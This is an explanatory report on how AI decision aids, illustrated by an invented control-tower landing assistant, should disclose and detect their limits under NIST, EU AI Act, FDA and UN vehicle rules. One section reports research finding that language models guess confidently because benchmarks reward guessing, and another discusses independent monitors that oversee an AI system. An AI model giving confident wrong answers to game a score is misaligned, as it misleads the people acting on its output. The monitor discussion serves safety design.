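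One way to find those terms is to interview operators before writing the requirements. The playbook's references include the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (2018) by McDermott and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The guide helps engineers interview operators about their work and turn the answers into design requirements. One of its themes is calibrated trust, which means relying on the system only when it is reliable. An engineer who asked controllers what would make them doubt a landing order might hear "anything that keeps the runway blocked longer than usual". The engineer would then have a possible limit and a sign of it that controllers already notice.

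NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to a notice in the online edition, and will update the playbook afterwards. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. MAP 2.2 is not about any of these, so it may well survive, but organisations should cite the 2023 version by date. In April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* overview, NIST released a concept note for a profile that would guide operators of critical infrastructure towards more specific practices.

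### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

For high-risk systems, Article 13 of the AI Act requires the *provider* (usually the developer) to give the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system) instructions for use. These must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and comprehensible to deployers. They must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe the measures for human oversight and the circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including those that arise from foreseeable misuse.

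A warning that a system "may be less accurate in poor conditions" would be hard to defend under these provisions, because it gives no level of accuracy and barely identifies a circumstance. But the article doesn't explicitly require a separate accuracy figure for each circumstance. A provider could report 95% accuracy overall and state that snow clearance may reduce it, without disclosing that accuracy then falls to 50%.

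Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the people who oversee it "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", monitor it and spot unexpected behaviour. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

The two articles therefore have different audiences. Article 13 gets the information to the organisation, where it could stay with a safety manager and never reach the operators. Article 26 helps close this gap by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's requirements apply less directly in aviation, because EASA has to take them into account in its own rules, which would then apply to the tower.

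None of these duties is in force yet for high-risk systems. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postpones the deadlines, as described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU laws in Annex I.

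Two of the explanatory recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) could also narrow the duties. One allows the Commission to limit particular requirements where a product's own safety law gives the same or better protection. The other explains when an AI system counts as a "safety component", which can make it high-risk. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, but not if it is intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or efficiency. A provider might therefore present an AI adviser as an efficiency tool and argue that Articles 13 and 14 don't apply, even though operators could over-rely on it just as much.

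### The unfinished European standards

Providers will look to European standards for the details. Once the Commission has cited a *harmonised standard* in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply. The first standard to be cited is EN 18286, on quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Following it creates a presumption of compliance with Article 17, but not with Articles 13 and 14.

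The standards body now covers those two articles in separate drafts. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry, lists a single draft from March 2026 that covered both subjects, titled "Transparency and human oversight". DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the German standards institute published the draft for comment in August under the title "Human oversight", with a deadline of 7 October 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a separate draft for transparency, prEN 18229-2.

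The oversight draft has clauses on the operator's reaction time, on overload, and on cases in which no person could intervene in time. It distinguishes between continuous monitoring, alerts that prompt a person to intervene, and reviews after the event. The contents list published by DIN also includes training material, instructions for use and testing for automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance. The testing is the most useful of these here. Committees may still change any of this after the consultation.

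WITNESS, a human rights organisation with a seat on the standards committees, reports in *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) that the remaining AI Act standards will probably arrive in early 2027. That would leave providers of Annex III systems less than a year to apply them. WITNESS also reports that company representatives fill most of the committee places. Few committee members are therefore likely to be operators who will have to read the instructions during a shift.

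### What the FDA expects on labels

A medical device's "labelling" includes its manual and other accompanying information as well as the sticker on the box. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that labelling explain how the device uses AI, what input it needs and what its output means. It should also state the device's known limitations, how well it performed and on what data. For example, a doctor who treats children needs to know if a manufacturer developed a lesion detector with scans from adults.

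The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts had already published guiding principles on transparency for such devices in 2024. These cover who needs information, when they need it, and what it should contain. A hospital choosing between two detectors needs their error rates before it signs a contract. A radiologist needs to know, while she is looking at a scan, that it is a type the detector handles badly. The principles are useful for planning, but like the draft guidance, they are not binding.

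### Model cards, manuals, training and messages

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), which the playbook cites. The card's most valuable feature is that it reports results separately for relevant groups and conditions, since an overall score can hide a serious weakness. The Pentagon's manual requires model cards, while the FDA's draft guidance makes the format optional.

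A controller is unlikely to read one. The same limit therefore has to appear in several places, in a form that suits each reader.

| Vehicle | Who reads it | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Buyers, engineers, assessors | Before purchase and after a new version | Describes the model without its operators |
| Instructions for use | Managers, safety staff, trainers | Before installation and when writing local procedures | Operators may never open them |
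| Training | Operators | Before first use and at refresher courses | People forget it |
| On-screen message | The operator on duty | When the condition arises | The system has to detect the condition |

Training is a better way than on-screen messages to tell controllers about the plough limit, perhaps with a line on the tower's existing snow-clearance checklist. On-screen messages can arrive when the operator needs them, but the tower assistant has no data on ploughs, so it can't display a message when they are present. A permanent message would avoid this problem, but controllers would soon stop noticing it.

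Someone also has to keep the four versions consistent. If a developer retrains the assistant and updates only the model card, controllers will keep following the old limits. A simple remedy is to number each limit and list every document, lesson and message that contains it.

### Rewriting a vague warning

In an invented example, a supplier's handbook contains the sentence "The assistant may be less accurate in poor conditions." No test could show that this is false, because "may" allows for any result, "less accurate" has no figure, and "poor conditions" has no boundary. The sentence would be correct for a tower that found half the proposals wrong during snow clearance, and also for a tower that found no change in accuracy.

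To replace it, the supplier replays recorded traffic from two winters. Experienced controllers judge each sequence without knowing whether it came from the assistant or a colleague. The assistant gets 200 of 400 proposals wrong during 40 separate snow clearances, and 100 of 5,000 wrong in the other conditions in its operating domain. In the first 15 minutes after the last plough leaves, while traffic is still catching up, it gets 18 of 90 wrong, and then the error rate returns to normal.

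| Element | Rewritten statement |
|---|---|
| Condition | From the moment the first plough enters the runway until 15 minutes after the last one leaves |
| Error rate inside | 50% with ploughs on the runway (200 of 400); 20% in the next 15 minutes (18 of 90) |
| Error rate outside | 2% (100 of 5,000) |
| Cue | The controller gives the first plough permission to enter the runway |
| Action | Switch the assistant off and sequence by hand until the 15 minutes are over |
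| Supporting tests | Replay of 40 clearances from two winters; simulator trial with 12 controllers |

The assistant's errors come from aircraft spending longer on the runway, but the cue given to the controller is ploughing. She has to give every plough permission to enter the runway, so she can't miss when ploughing starts, and it starts before the errors do. An engineer might have written "when runway occupancy exceeds 70 seconds", but a controller doesn't time each aircraft.

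The accuracy of the measured error rate depends on the number of clearances as well as the number of proposals. If the 400 proposals were independent, the 50% error rate would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. But proposals from one clearance share the same ploughs and queue of aircraft, so they tend to go wrong together. In the worst case, the test has only 40 independent results, one per clearance, and the margin grows to about 15 points. Even then, the true rate would be at least a third, far above 2%, and the advice would be the same.

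The replay supports only the error rates. To test the cue and the action, the supplier trains 12 controllers with the new statement and runs each through two simulated clearances. In 22 of the 24 sessions, the controller switches the assistant off before accepting a proposal. In the other two, a radio call comes in just after the controller admits the plough, and the controller forgets to switch the assistant off. The supplier can add the switch-off step to the snow-clearance checklist and repeat the trial.

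The version for the tower can be much shorter than the table: "When ploughs are on the runway, half of all proposals are wrong. Switch the system off when you admit the first plough, and switch it back on 15 minutes after the last one leaves." The full figures belong in the instructions for use, where the airport's safety staff can check them against what they see in their own winter. If they find that a third of the proposals are wrong during runway inspections too, they can show the supplier that its statement is incomplete.

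Choosing the action takes more than the model's error rate. Write *h* for the controller's error rate when she works by hand, and keep *e*, *a* and *r* from the earlier formula for the model's error rate, the share of wrong proposals she accepts and the share of right ones she spoils. Using the assistant reduces errors only if *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *r* is smaller than *h*, which means that

*e* < (*h* − *r*) / (*a* − *r*).

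With *h* = 3%, *r* = 2% and *a* = 80%, the assistant reduces errors only where its own error rate is below 1.3%. Its rate in normal conditions is 2%, so it would increase errors even there. If better training cut the share of wrong proposals the operator accepts to 30%, the threshold would rise to 3.6%, and the assistant would reduce errors in normal conditions. A model card that gives *e* for every condition may still not show operators when to switch the system off, because that also depends on how they behave, which only a test of the whole team can measure.

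### Proof that operators understood

Most of these texts require or recommend that someone write the limits down. Far fewer require evidence that operators understood them.

MAP 2.2 and MAP 3.4 are both voluntary. MAP 2.2 is about documentation. The playbook's suggestion to find out whether users correctly understand the system's output comes close to testing whether they know its limits, but a controller can understand that the assistant is proposing the KLM flight second without knowing when to distrust it. MAP 3.4 is stronger because it calls for the organisation to assess operators' proficiency as well as define it, and an examination on limits would be a natural way to do so.

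Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions to be comprehensible but doesn't prescribe testing them with readers. Article 14 requires that overseers be "enabled" to understand the system's limits, which is ambiguous. A regulator could expect proof that some overseers do understand them, while a provider could reply that supplying clear instructions and a training video is enough, even if nobody watches the video. The clause on automation bias in the draft European standard might settle part of this by requiring a test. However, a person can pass a test for over-reliance by being suspicious of the system in general, so passing wouldn't quite show that she knows its limits.

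In 2026 the European Parliament and Council weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy, citing the burden on smaller firms. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were literate in AI, but now they only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. An employer can point to the course it offered, and what the staff learned from it matters less. That may be reasonable for an office that uses a chatbot to draft letters, but in a control tower it is a poor substitute for a test.

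Two documents from outside this group go further. The Pentagon's manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, even outside its normal performance. An operator who can do that has understood the limits, wherever she learned them. The FDA's nonbinding human factors guidance recommends that manufacturers check users' knowledge of a limit in the validation trial if safe use depends on it.

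Medicines regulators have shown that a general requirement is feasible. EU law requires drug companies to consult patients about the leaflet in the box. The European Commission's 2009 readability guideline sets a target that, for each question, 90% of participants can find the information and 90% of those can show that they understand it. In practice, 16 out of 20 people have to find the answer and get it right. An AI supplier could run the same test on its instructions in a few days.

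A controller's test questions should describe situations rather than ask her to recite the rule. Suppose a test has twelve questions, and the plough limit applies in six, including one in which the last plough left ten minutes ago. The other six describe similar situations where the limit doesn't apply, such as a plough waiting beside the runway for permission, or an inspection car on the runway. A controller who always answers "switch it off" gets the first six right and the other six wrong, so the examiner should score the two groups separately. Someone who remembers only that snow is a problem will probably get the waiting plough wrong.

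## Requiring the system to recognise its own limits

In the invented trial of the plough warning, controllers who knew the rule still forgot it in two of 24 sessions, and a better handbook wouldn't have helped them. An operator with 20 seconds to veto a change has no time to look anything up and may not remember which of forty limits applies. The argument for making the system check its own limits is that it already processes every input, so it can compare each one with those limits without getting tired or distracted.

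The operator also can't see some limits, such as a near-tie between the two best landing orders. The assistant has a score for each order, so it can detect the near-tie and withhold its proposal. The argument for requiring the assistant to recognise its own limits is weaker for snow clearance, because the controller can see the ploughs and the assistant has no data on them.

### Knowledge limits as a design principle

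The NIST report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021, NISTIR 8312) proposes four principles for explainable systems. The first three are that a system should give reasons for its output, that its users should be able to understand those reasons, and that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The fourth, knowledge limits, is that the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

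Their example is a program that identifies bird species. If a user submits a photo of an apple, the input is outside the program's domain, and the program should report that it can't find a bird. If the photo shows a bird but is too blurry, the program's confidence falls below an internal threshold, and it should report that the image quality is too low. The user needs to know which has happened, because a sharper photo can fix only the second problem. In the tower, a near-tie may disappear with the next radar update, but the controller will have to handle a helicopter outside the operating domain until it lands.

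The 2020 draft of the principle was weaker. According to Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020), it allowed a system to operate under the conditions it was designed for "or" when it had sufficient confidence in its output, while the final text has "and". Under the draft wording, a program that was 96% confident that an apple was a cardinal would have complied. In comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called knowledge limits perhaps the most important of the principles and said other discussions of explainable AI often neglect it.

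NISTIR 8312 doesn't set a confidence threshold or a test. MEASURE 2.6, an outcome in NIST's voluntary risk framework, comes closer to a test requirement. It calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits", with metrics covering real-time monitoring and response times for failures. MAP 2.2 only calls for organisations to document those limits. MEASURE 2.6 is also broader than a duty to abstain, because it applies even when the system doesn't detect that it has passed its limits.

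If the tower assistant stops making proposals when it reaches its limits, the controller sees the same screen as when the current order needs no change. A safer design would remove the sequence numbers from the strips and explain why the assistant has stopped, so that she can't mistake an abstention for agreement with the current order.

### Confidence scores and thresholds

The simplest way to decide when to abstain is to use the model's confidence. Many models attach a probability to each answer. These probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Developers check this on cases with known answers, and can often correct an overconfident model by rescaling its scores. They then choose a confidence threshold below which the system passes the case to a person.

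Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases, 800 with 95% confidence and 200 with 70%. If it is calibrated, it makes 40 errors in the first group and 60 in the second. If the system refers cases below 85% confidence to a person, it refers a fifth of the cases, and these contain three fifths of the errors.

A model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not show which answers are likely to be wrong. If a model reports 90% confidence for every case and gets 90% of them right, no confidence threshold can separate its errors from its right answers. The supplier should therefore report, along with calibration, what share of the errors falls below the threshold and what share of the right answers the system would pass to a human unnecessarily.

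### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Confidence scores can fail badly on inputs unlike the training data. A classifier usually converts its raw scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose the bird program knows three species, and a red apple gets a raw score of 5 for cardinal and 1 for each of the others. The probability of a cardinal is then

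*e*⁵ / (*e*⁵ + *e*¹ + *e*¹) = 96%.

The three probabilities must add up to 100%, so the program cannot indicate that the apple is not a bird. *Out-of-distribution detection* adds a separate check, such as measuring how far the new input is from the training data.

In a 2025 position paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues criticise popular versions of this check that use the classifier's own confidence or internal features. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane, because it learned only what separates the two. They argue that low confidence can mean an input is difficult rather than unfamiliar, and that distance in the model's features isn't the same as unfamiliarity.

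Even a good detector produces many false alarms if unfamiliar sequences are rare. Suppose a tower handles 9,000 sequences a month, of which 100 are unlike the training data. A detector that flags 90% of the unfamiliar sequences and 5% of the familiar ones will raise 90 correct alarms and 445 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is correct. The developer can reduce the false alarms by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector will then miss more of the unfamiliar sequences.

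### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* produces a set of answers instead of one, with a mathematical guarantee that the set includes the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

The developer starts with cases that have known answers and were not used to train the model. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model rated the right answer as unlikely. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, for *n* cases and an allowed error rate α, the cut-off is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

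If the cut-off is 0.8, the set for a new case includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%. If the assistant gives one landing order a probability of 93%, the set contains only that order, and the assistant proposes it. If two orders have probabilities of 48% and 45%, both are in the set, and the assistant can pass the decision to the controller.

This can be proved by ranking the new case's score together with the 99 earlier ones. If the new case comes from the same mix of situations as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right answer. The 90% chance holds even for a poor model, although its sets will tend to be large.

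The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the cases makes no difference. A developer who sets the cut-off with cases from July and uses it in January breaks this assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds when conditions become unfamiliar. Some variants adjust the cut-off for a change in conditions, but they require either information about how the mix of cases has changed or prompt feedback on which answers were right.

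The guarantee can be misleading even when the assumption holds. It is an average over all cases, so if snow makes up 5% of cases, a system can reach 90% by including the right answer 92% of the time in normal conditions and only 52% of the time in snow. The guarantee also covers the sets, not the proposals the controller sees. Suppose 800 of 1,000 sets contain a single order, which the assistant proposes, and all 100 sets that miss the right answer are among them. The assistant meets its 90% target, but 12.5% of its proposals are wrong.

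### Language models that decline to answer

Language models can say when they can't answer a question, but studies from 2025 found that they often don't. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with no known answer, missing information or a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science. Careful instructions helped but didn't solve the problem.

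One explanation is that developers have rewarded guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI, where several of the researchers worked, illustrated this with two of its models on a test of short factual questions.

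| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model scores higher if the test counts only right answers. The newer model's rate of right answers was two percentage points lower, but its rate of wrong answers was 49 points lower, which is much better for anyone who has to act on the answers. Still, more than half of the newer model's answers were wrong (26 out of 48), so the fact that it gave an answer was poor evidence that the answer was right.

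Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence target *t* in the test and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 points by answering, so it would score better by declining. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and newer ones may abstain more reliably. A buyer should ask for results on questions from the intended job, because the error rate among answered questions depends heavily on their difficulty.

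### When abstention reduces the team's errors

A system that abstains well when tested alone can still make the team perform worse. For example, a model that makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases might pass 200 cases to the operator, including 60 that it would have got wrong. It then makes 40 errors in the 800 cases it keeps. If the operator gets more than 60 of the other 200 wrong, the team makes more errors than the model would have made by answering every case.

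| Operator's accuracy on the 200 cases | Her errors | Model's remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 70% | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 65% | 70 | 40 | 110 |

Without abstention, the total is 100, so abstention helps only if the operator gets more than 70% of the 200 cases the model passes on right. That threshold is the model's own accuracy on those cases, since it would have got 140 of them right. If a system passes on *n* cases and would have got *m* of them wrong, the break-even accuracy is 1 − *m*/*n*.

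A supplier cannot assume that a competent controller will do better than 70% on the 200 cases just because she gets 97% right on ordinary traffic. The system selects these cases because they are difficult, and they may be difficult for her too. They can also arrive together. If snow clearance causes 30 abstentions in an hour, she has to work out 30 difficult sequences by hand when she is busiest.

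The table also assumes that nobody checks the model's answers. If the operator would have corrected some of the 60 errors anyway, abstention has to beat a better alternative. With the rates from the tower example, she accepts 80% of wrong proposals and spoils 2% of right ones. Had the system made proposals in all 200 cases, she would have ended up with

60 × 0.8 + 140 × 0.02 = 50.8 errors.

Her break-even accuracy without a proposal is therefore 1 − 50.8/200, or about 75%, assuming she treats the other 800 proposals the same way in both arrangements. But she might become less careful with those if the system makes no proposal in doubtful cases.

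Only a test with operators can supply these numbers. Testers can have controllers sequence the cases the system abstains on under normal time pressure, with the abstentions bunched as they would be in service. For comparison, different controllers should work through the same cases with the system's proposals. If controllers get 80% right in a test with 50 independent cases, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the result doesn't rule out 70%. With 200 cases the margin is about 5.5 points. A threshold that suits experienced controllers may be wrong for new ones, and perhaps the system should abstain less often for them.

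### Takeover requests in cars

Road vehicle regulators have written detailed rules for when an automated system reaches its limits and has to hand over to a person. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. The system has to recognise every situation in which it must return control, and the manufacturer has to declare the types of situation. The handover starts with a *transition demand*, a visual signal with a sound or vibration. The car also shuts off films and other entertainment on its built-in screens.

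For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins this stop, called a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, and should generally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, a car that keeps its speed covers 361 metres during the wait. Braking takes at least

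36.1² / (2 × 4) = 163 metres,

so the demand has to start at least 524 metres before the exit.

For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, the system has to issue the demand as soon as it detects the event and keep driving during the handover. A lane-keeping system therefore has to cope for at least 10 seconds with a situation that it can't handle indefinitely, unless a severe failure justifies an immediate stop. This is stricter than requiring the system to recognise a limit, because it has to do so while it can still act safely.

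The regulation also requires evidence that the driver is ready to take over. The system has to treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, have each indicated availability in the last 30 seconds. When it does so, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, the system has to issue a transition demand.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible throughout, so most of its timed warnings concern the driver's attention.

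| | Regulation 157 | Regulation 171, original version |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | When the system detects an unplanned limit, or in advance of a planned one | After 5 seconds of looking away, or 5 seconds with hands off the wheel (up to 10 if the driver is watching the road) |
| Escalation | Within 4 seconds, with vibration | Within 3 seconds for eyes, 10 for hands |
| Fallback | Controlled stop, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand | Stopping function, no later than 10 seconds after the first escalated warning |

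The 10 seconds in the last row is a minimum under Regulation 157, which guarantees the driver some time before the car stops, and a maximum under Regulation 171, which limits how long the car can continue with an inattentive driver. A driver who looks away and ignores every warning can travel for up to 18 seconds before the stopping function starts, or 650 metres at 130 km/h.

Regulation 171 is more lenient about the system's own limits. The system must "aim to" detect them, a phrase the regulation uses where success isn't always achievable. If the system detects that it has passed a limit, it must notify the driver at once and withdraw its assistance in a controllable way. If it can't detect a declared limit at all, the manufacturer must document this and convince the approval authority that the car is still safe. A similar rule could require the tower assistant's supplier to disclose that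 the assistant can't detect ploughs and show that the controller's checklist makes up for this.

Both regulations combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety case with tests on tracks and public roads. In one track test under Regulation 171, the car takes a bend fast enough to exceed the manufacturer's declared limit on cornering force. The authority also chooses a road route on which the car should approach its declared limits, including some that end suddenly. These tests can show whether a warning comes in time, but testing whether drivers take over well also requires drivers who were thinking about something else when the warning came. UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement and can't directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged.

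The attention rules are already changing. Adopted amendments to Regulation 171 allow some systems to skip hands-on requests and start manoeuvres themselves (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024). A UN working party has since adopted further draft amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway welcomed the draft's improvements to driver monitoring but warned that the wider scope for hands-off driving could bring assistance systems too close to automated ones.

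### A machine's limits in judging itself

All these mechanisms depend on the system to detect the problem, and machines, too, have a limited ability to judge their own limits. If a faulty speed reading makes the assistant choose the wrong order, the same reading can make it highly confident in that order. A car that mistakes a white lorry for bright sky won't issue a transition demand, because it detects a clear road. Self-assessment works best for sources of uncertainty that developers anticipated, and developers also had the best chance of removing the errors those sources cause.

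One reply is an independent monitor, a separate and usually simpler program that can stop the system or alert the operator. A monitor in the tower might use the ground radar to detect vehicles on the runway and disable the assistant whenever it finds one. It wouldn't need any information about landing orders.

The monitor's benefit depends on how independent it is of the assistant. Suppose the assistant's check misses 20 of every 100 errors, and the monitor would also miss one in five. If their failures are unrelated, only 4 errors get past both. But if 10 of the 20 come from a faulty data feed that the monitor also uses, it misses all 10 plus 2 of the other 10, so 12 get past both. A supplier who claims the lower figure should have to show which sensors, data and assumptions the two programs share.

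The other reply is to give operators enough raw information to notice a problem themselves. The HAIKU requirement for "unfiltered" displays is one example. Researchers who study joint work between people and machines have tried to turn this approach into general design rules. In *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics*, Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) drew up ten requirements, which they called partial and preliminary, for machines that work with people. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) developed this work into fourteen design rules after reviewing 120 articles and gathering two rounds of feedback from practitioners.

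One of their rules is that a display should arrange data so that users can quickly recognise an anomaly, even if they don't know what it is. A plot of how long each recent arrival spent on the runway would let the controller do this. During snow clearance the points would rise well above their usual level, so she could see that something had changed even if the assistant's confidence remained high. The plot would also work for causes nobody had listed, such as a fuel spill.

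Jalaeian and colleagues also recommend pop-up messages for simple, predictable situations and displays that are always present for complex, uncertain ones. This is a useful criticism of relying on abstention messages and takeover requests, which appear only if the machine detects its limit. The evidence for the rules is modest. Eight practitioners used an early version to evaluate five designs, and another 13 used a revised version to evaluate two technologies each. Their feedback made the rules easier to apply, but it doesn't measure how many machine errors operators catch with a display that follows them.

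Raw displays also take time to read, so a controller who has to study a plot before each veto may be no better off than one who has to consult a manual. The display is more useful if she can read it at a glance and an independent monitor alerts her to hazards the designers already know about, such as a plough on the runway. Testers can check the display and monitor together by disabling the assistant's own warning, feeding the assistant a faulty speed reading, and measuring how long the controller takes to notice.

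## Whether operators act on what they are told about limits

A line in the handbook or a plot of runway times reduces errors only if the controller acts on it. In the earlier formula, *a* is the share of wrong proposals she accepts, and *r* is the share of right proposals she spoils. A good statement of limits should lower *a* where the assistant is weak without raising *r* elsewhere.

People who rely on disclosure, including the lawmakers who wrote a duty to inform operators into the AI Act, broadly expect operators to act on what they are told about a system's limits. They think operators over-rely mainly because they don't know when the system fails. Sceptics expect operators either to carry on as before, because checking takes effort and most proposals are right, or to become warier of everything the system proposes and reject good advice along with bad.

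### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences between groups in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may be wrong.

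An earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found the same overall pattern. Across 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). They beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

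They also found no significant effect from displaying either the AI's confidence or an explanation. The 2026 analysis did find larger gains over unaided people when the AI gave an explanation, but that comparison was exploratory, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular tower. In the invented example, the controller is right 97% of the time and the assistant 95%, so based on the 2024 pattern, the team would be expected to do better than either alone. It did worse than both, because the controller corrected only 10 of the assistant's 50 errors and changed 19 of its correct proposals to wrong ones.

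### Warnings and expressions of doubt

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested warnings more directly. Its 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance test or estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then with a language model's advice. The advice came with a disclaimer, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or without an explicit final answer. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve *appropriate reliance*, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. That fits the sceptics' second prediction. If people take less bad advice but are no better at telling it from good advice, they have probably rejected more good advice too.

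How people respond to a model's doubt also depends on its wording. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which people followed fewer wrong answers when the model began with "I'm not sure, but...". In the original experiment, by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions. That phrase lowered their agreement with the model and raised their accuracy, while an impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

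Without phrases that express uncertainty, people find it hard to tell from a model's prose whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 online participants answers and explanations from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They then measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer was rated above a randomly chosen wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. It happened 75% to 78% of the time using the models' internal probabilities, but only 59% to 60% of the time using the participants' ratings. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors.

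The researchers then wrote versions that expressed low, medium or high confidence. To simulate a model that states its confidence accurately, they kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability. Participants' judgements improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. Across these experiments they agreed with it 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. A controller is in a stronger position because she can sequence aircraft herself. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all long since replaced, so the size of the gap may have changed.

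People who understand a system better can even be worse at checking its output. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote a cover letter with an assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Those who had read how the assistant worked understood it better than those who had read what it did, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The study was small and the task minor, but the result is a reason not to accept a good score on a comprehension test as proof that operators will catch mistakes.

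People may not learn much from the kind of error they see. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found no significant difference in reliance between errors on easy tasks and errors on hard ones, even though an error on an easy task might seem a better reason for doubt.

### Describing where a model fails

All of these warnings concern the model's uncertainty in general or about a single answer. A statement such as "half the proposals are wrong while ploughs are on the runway" instead names a condition the operator can recognise. The first research on such statements studied people who had to discover the condition themselves.

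Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had online workers judge objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. A worker could accept the advice, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting pays only when

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 80%.

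Marvin's errors followed a hidden rule, such as always being wrong about small circles. Workers gradually learned the rule from feedback. They earned more when the rule had one part ("red and square") than when it had two ("red and square, or small and circle"), and they did worse when the objects had more features.

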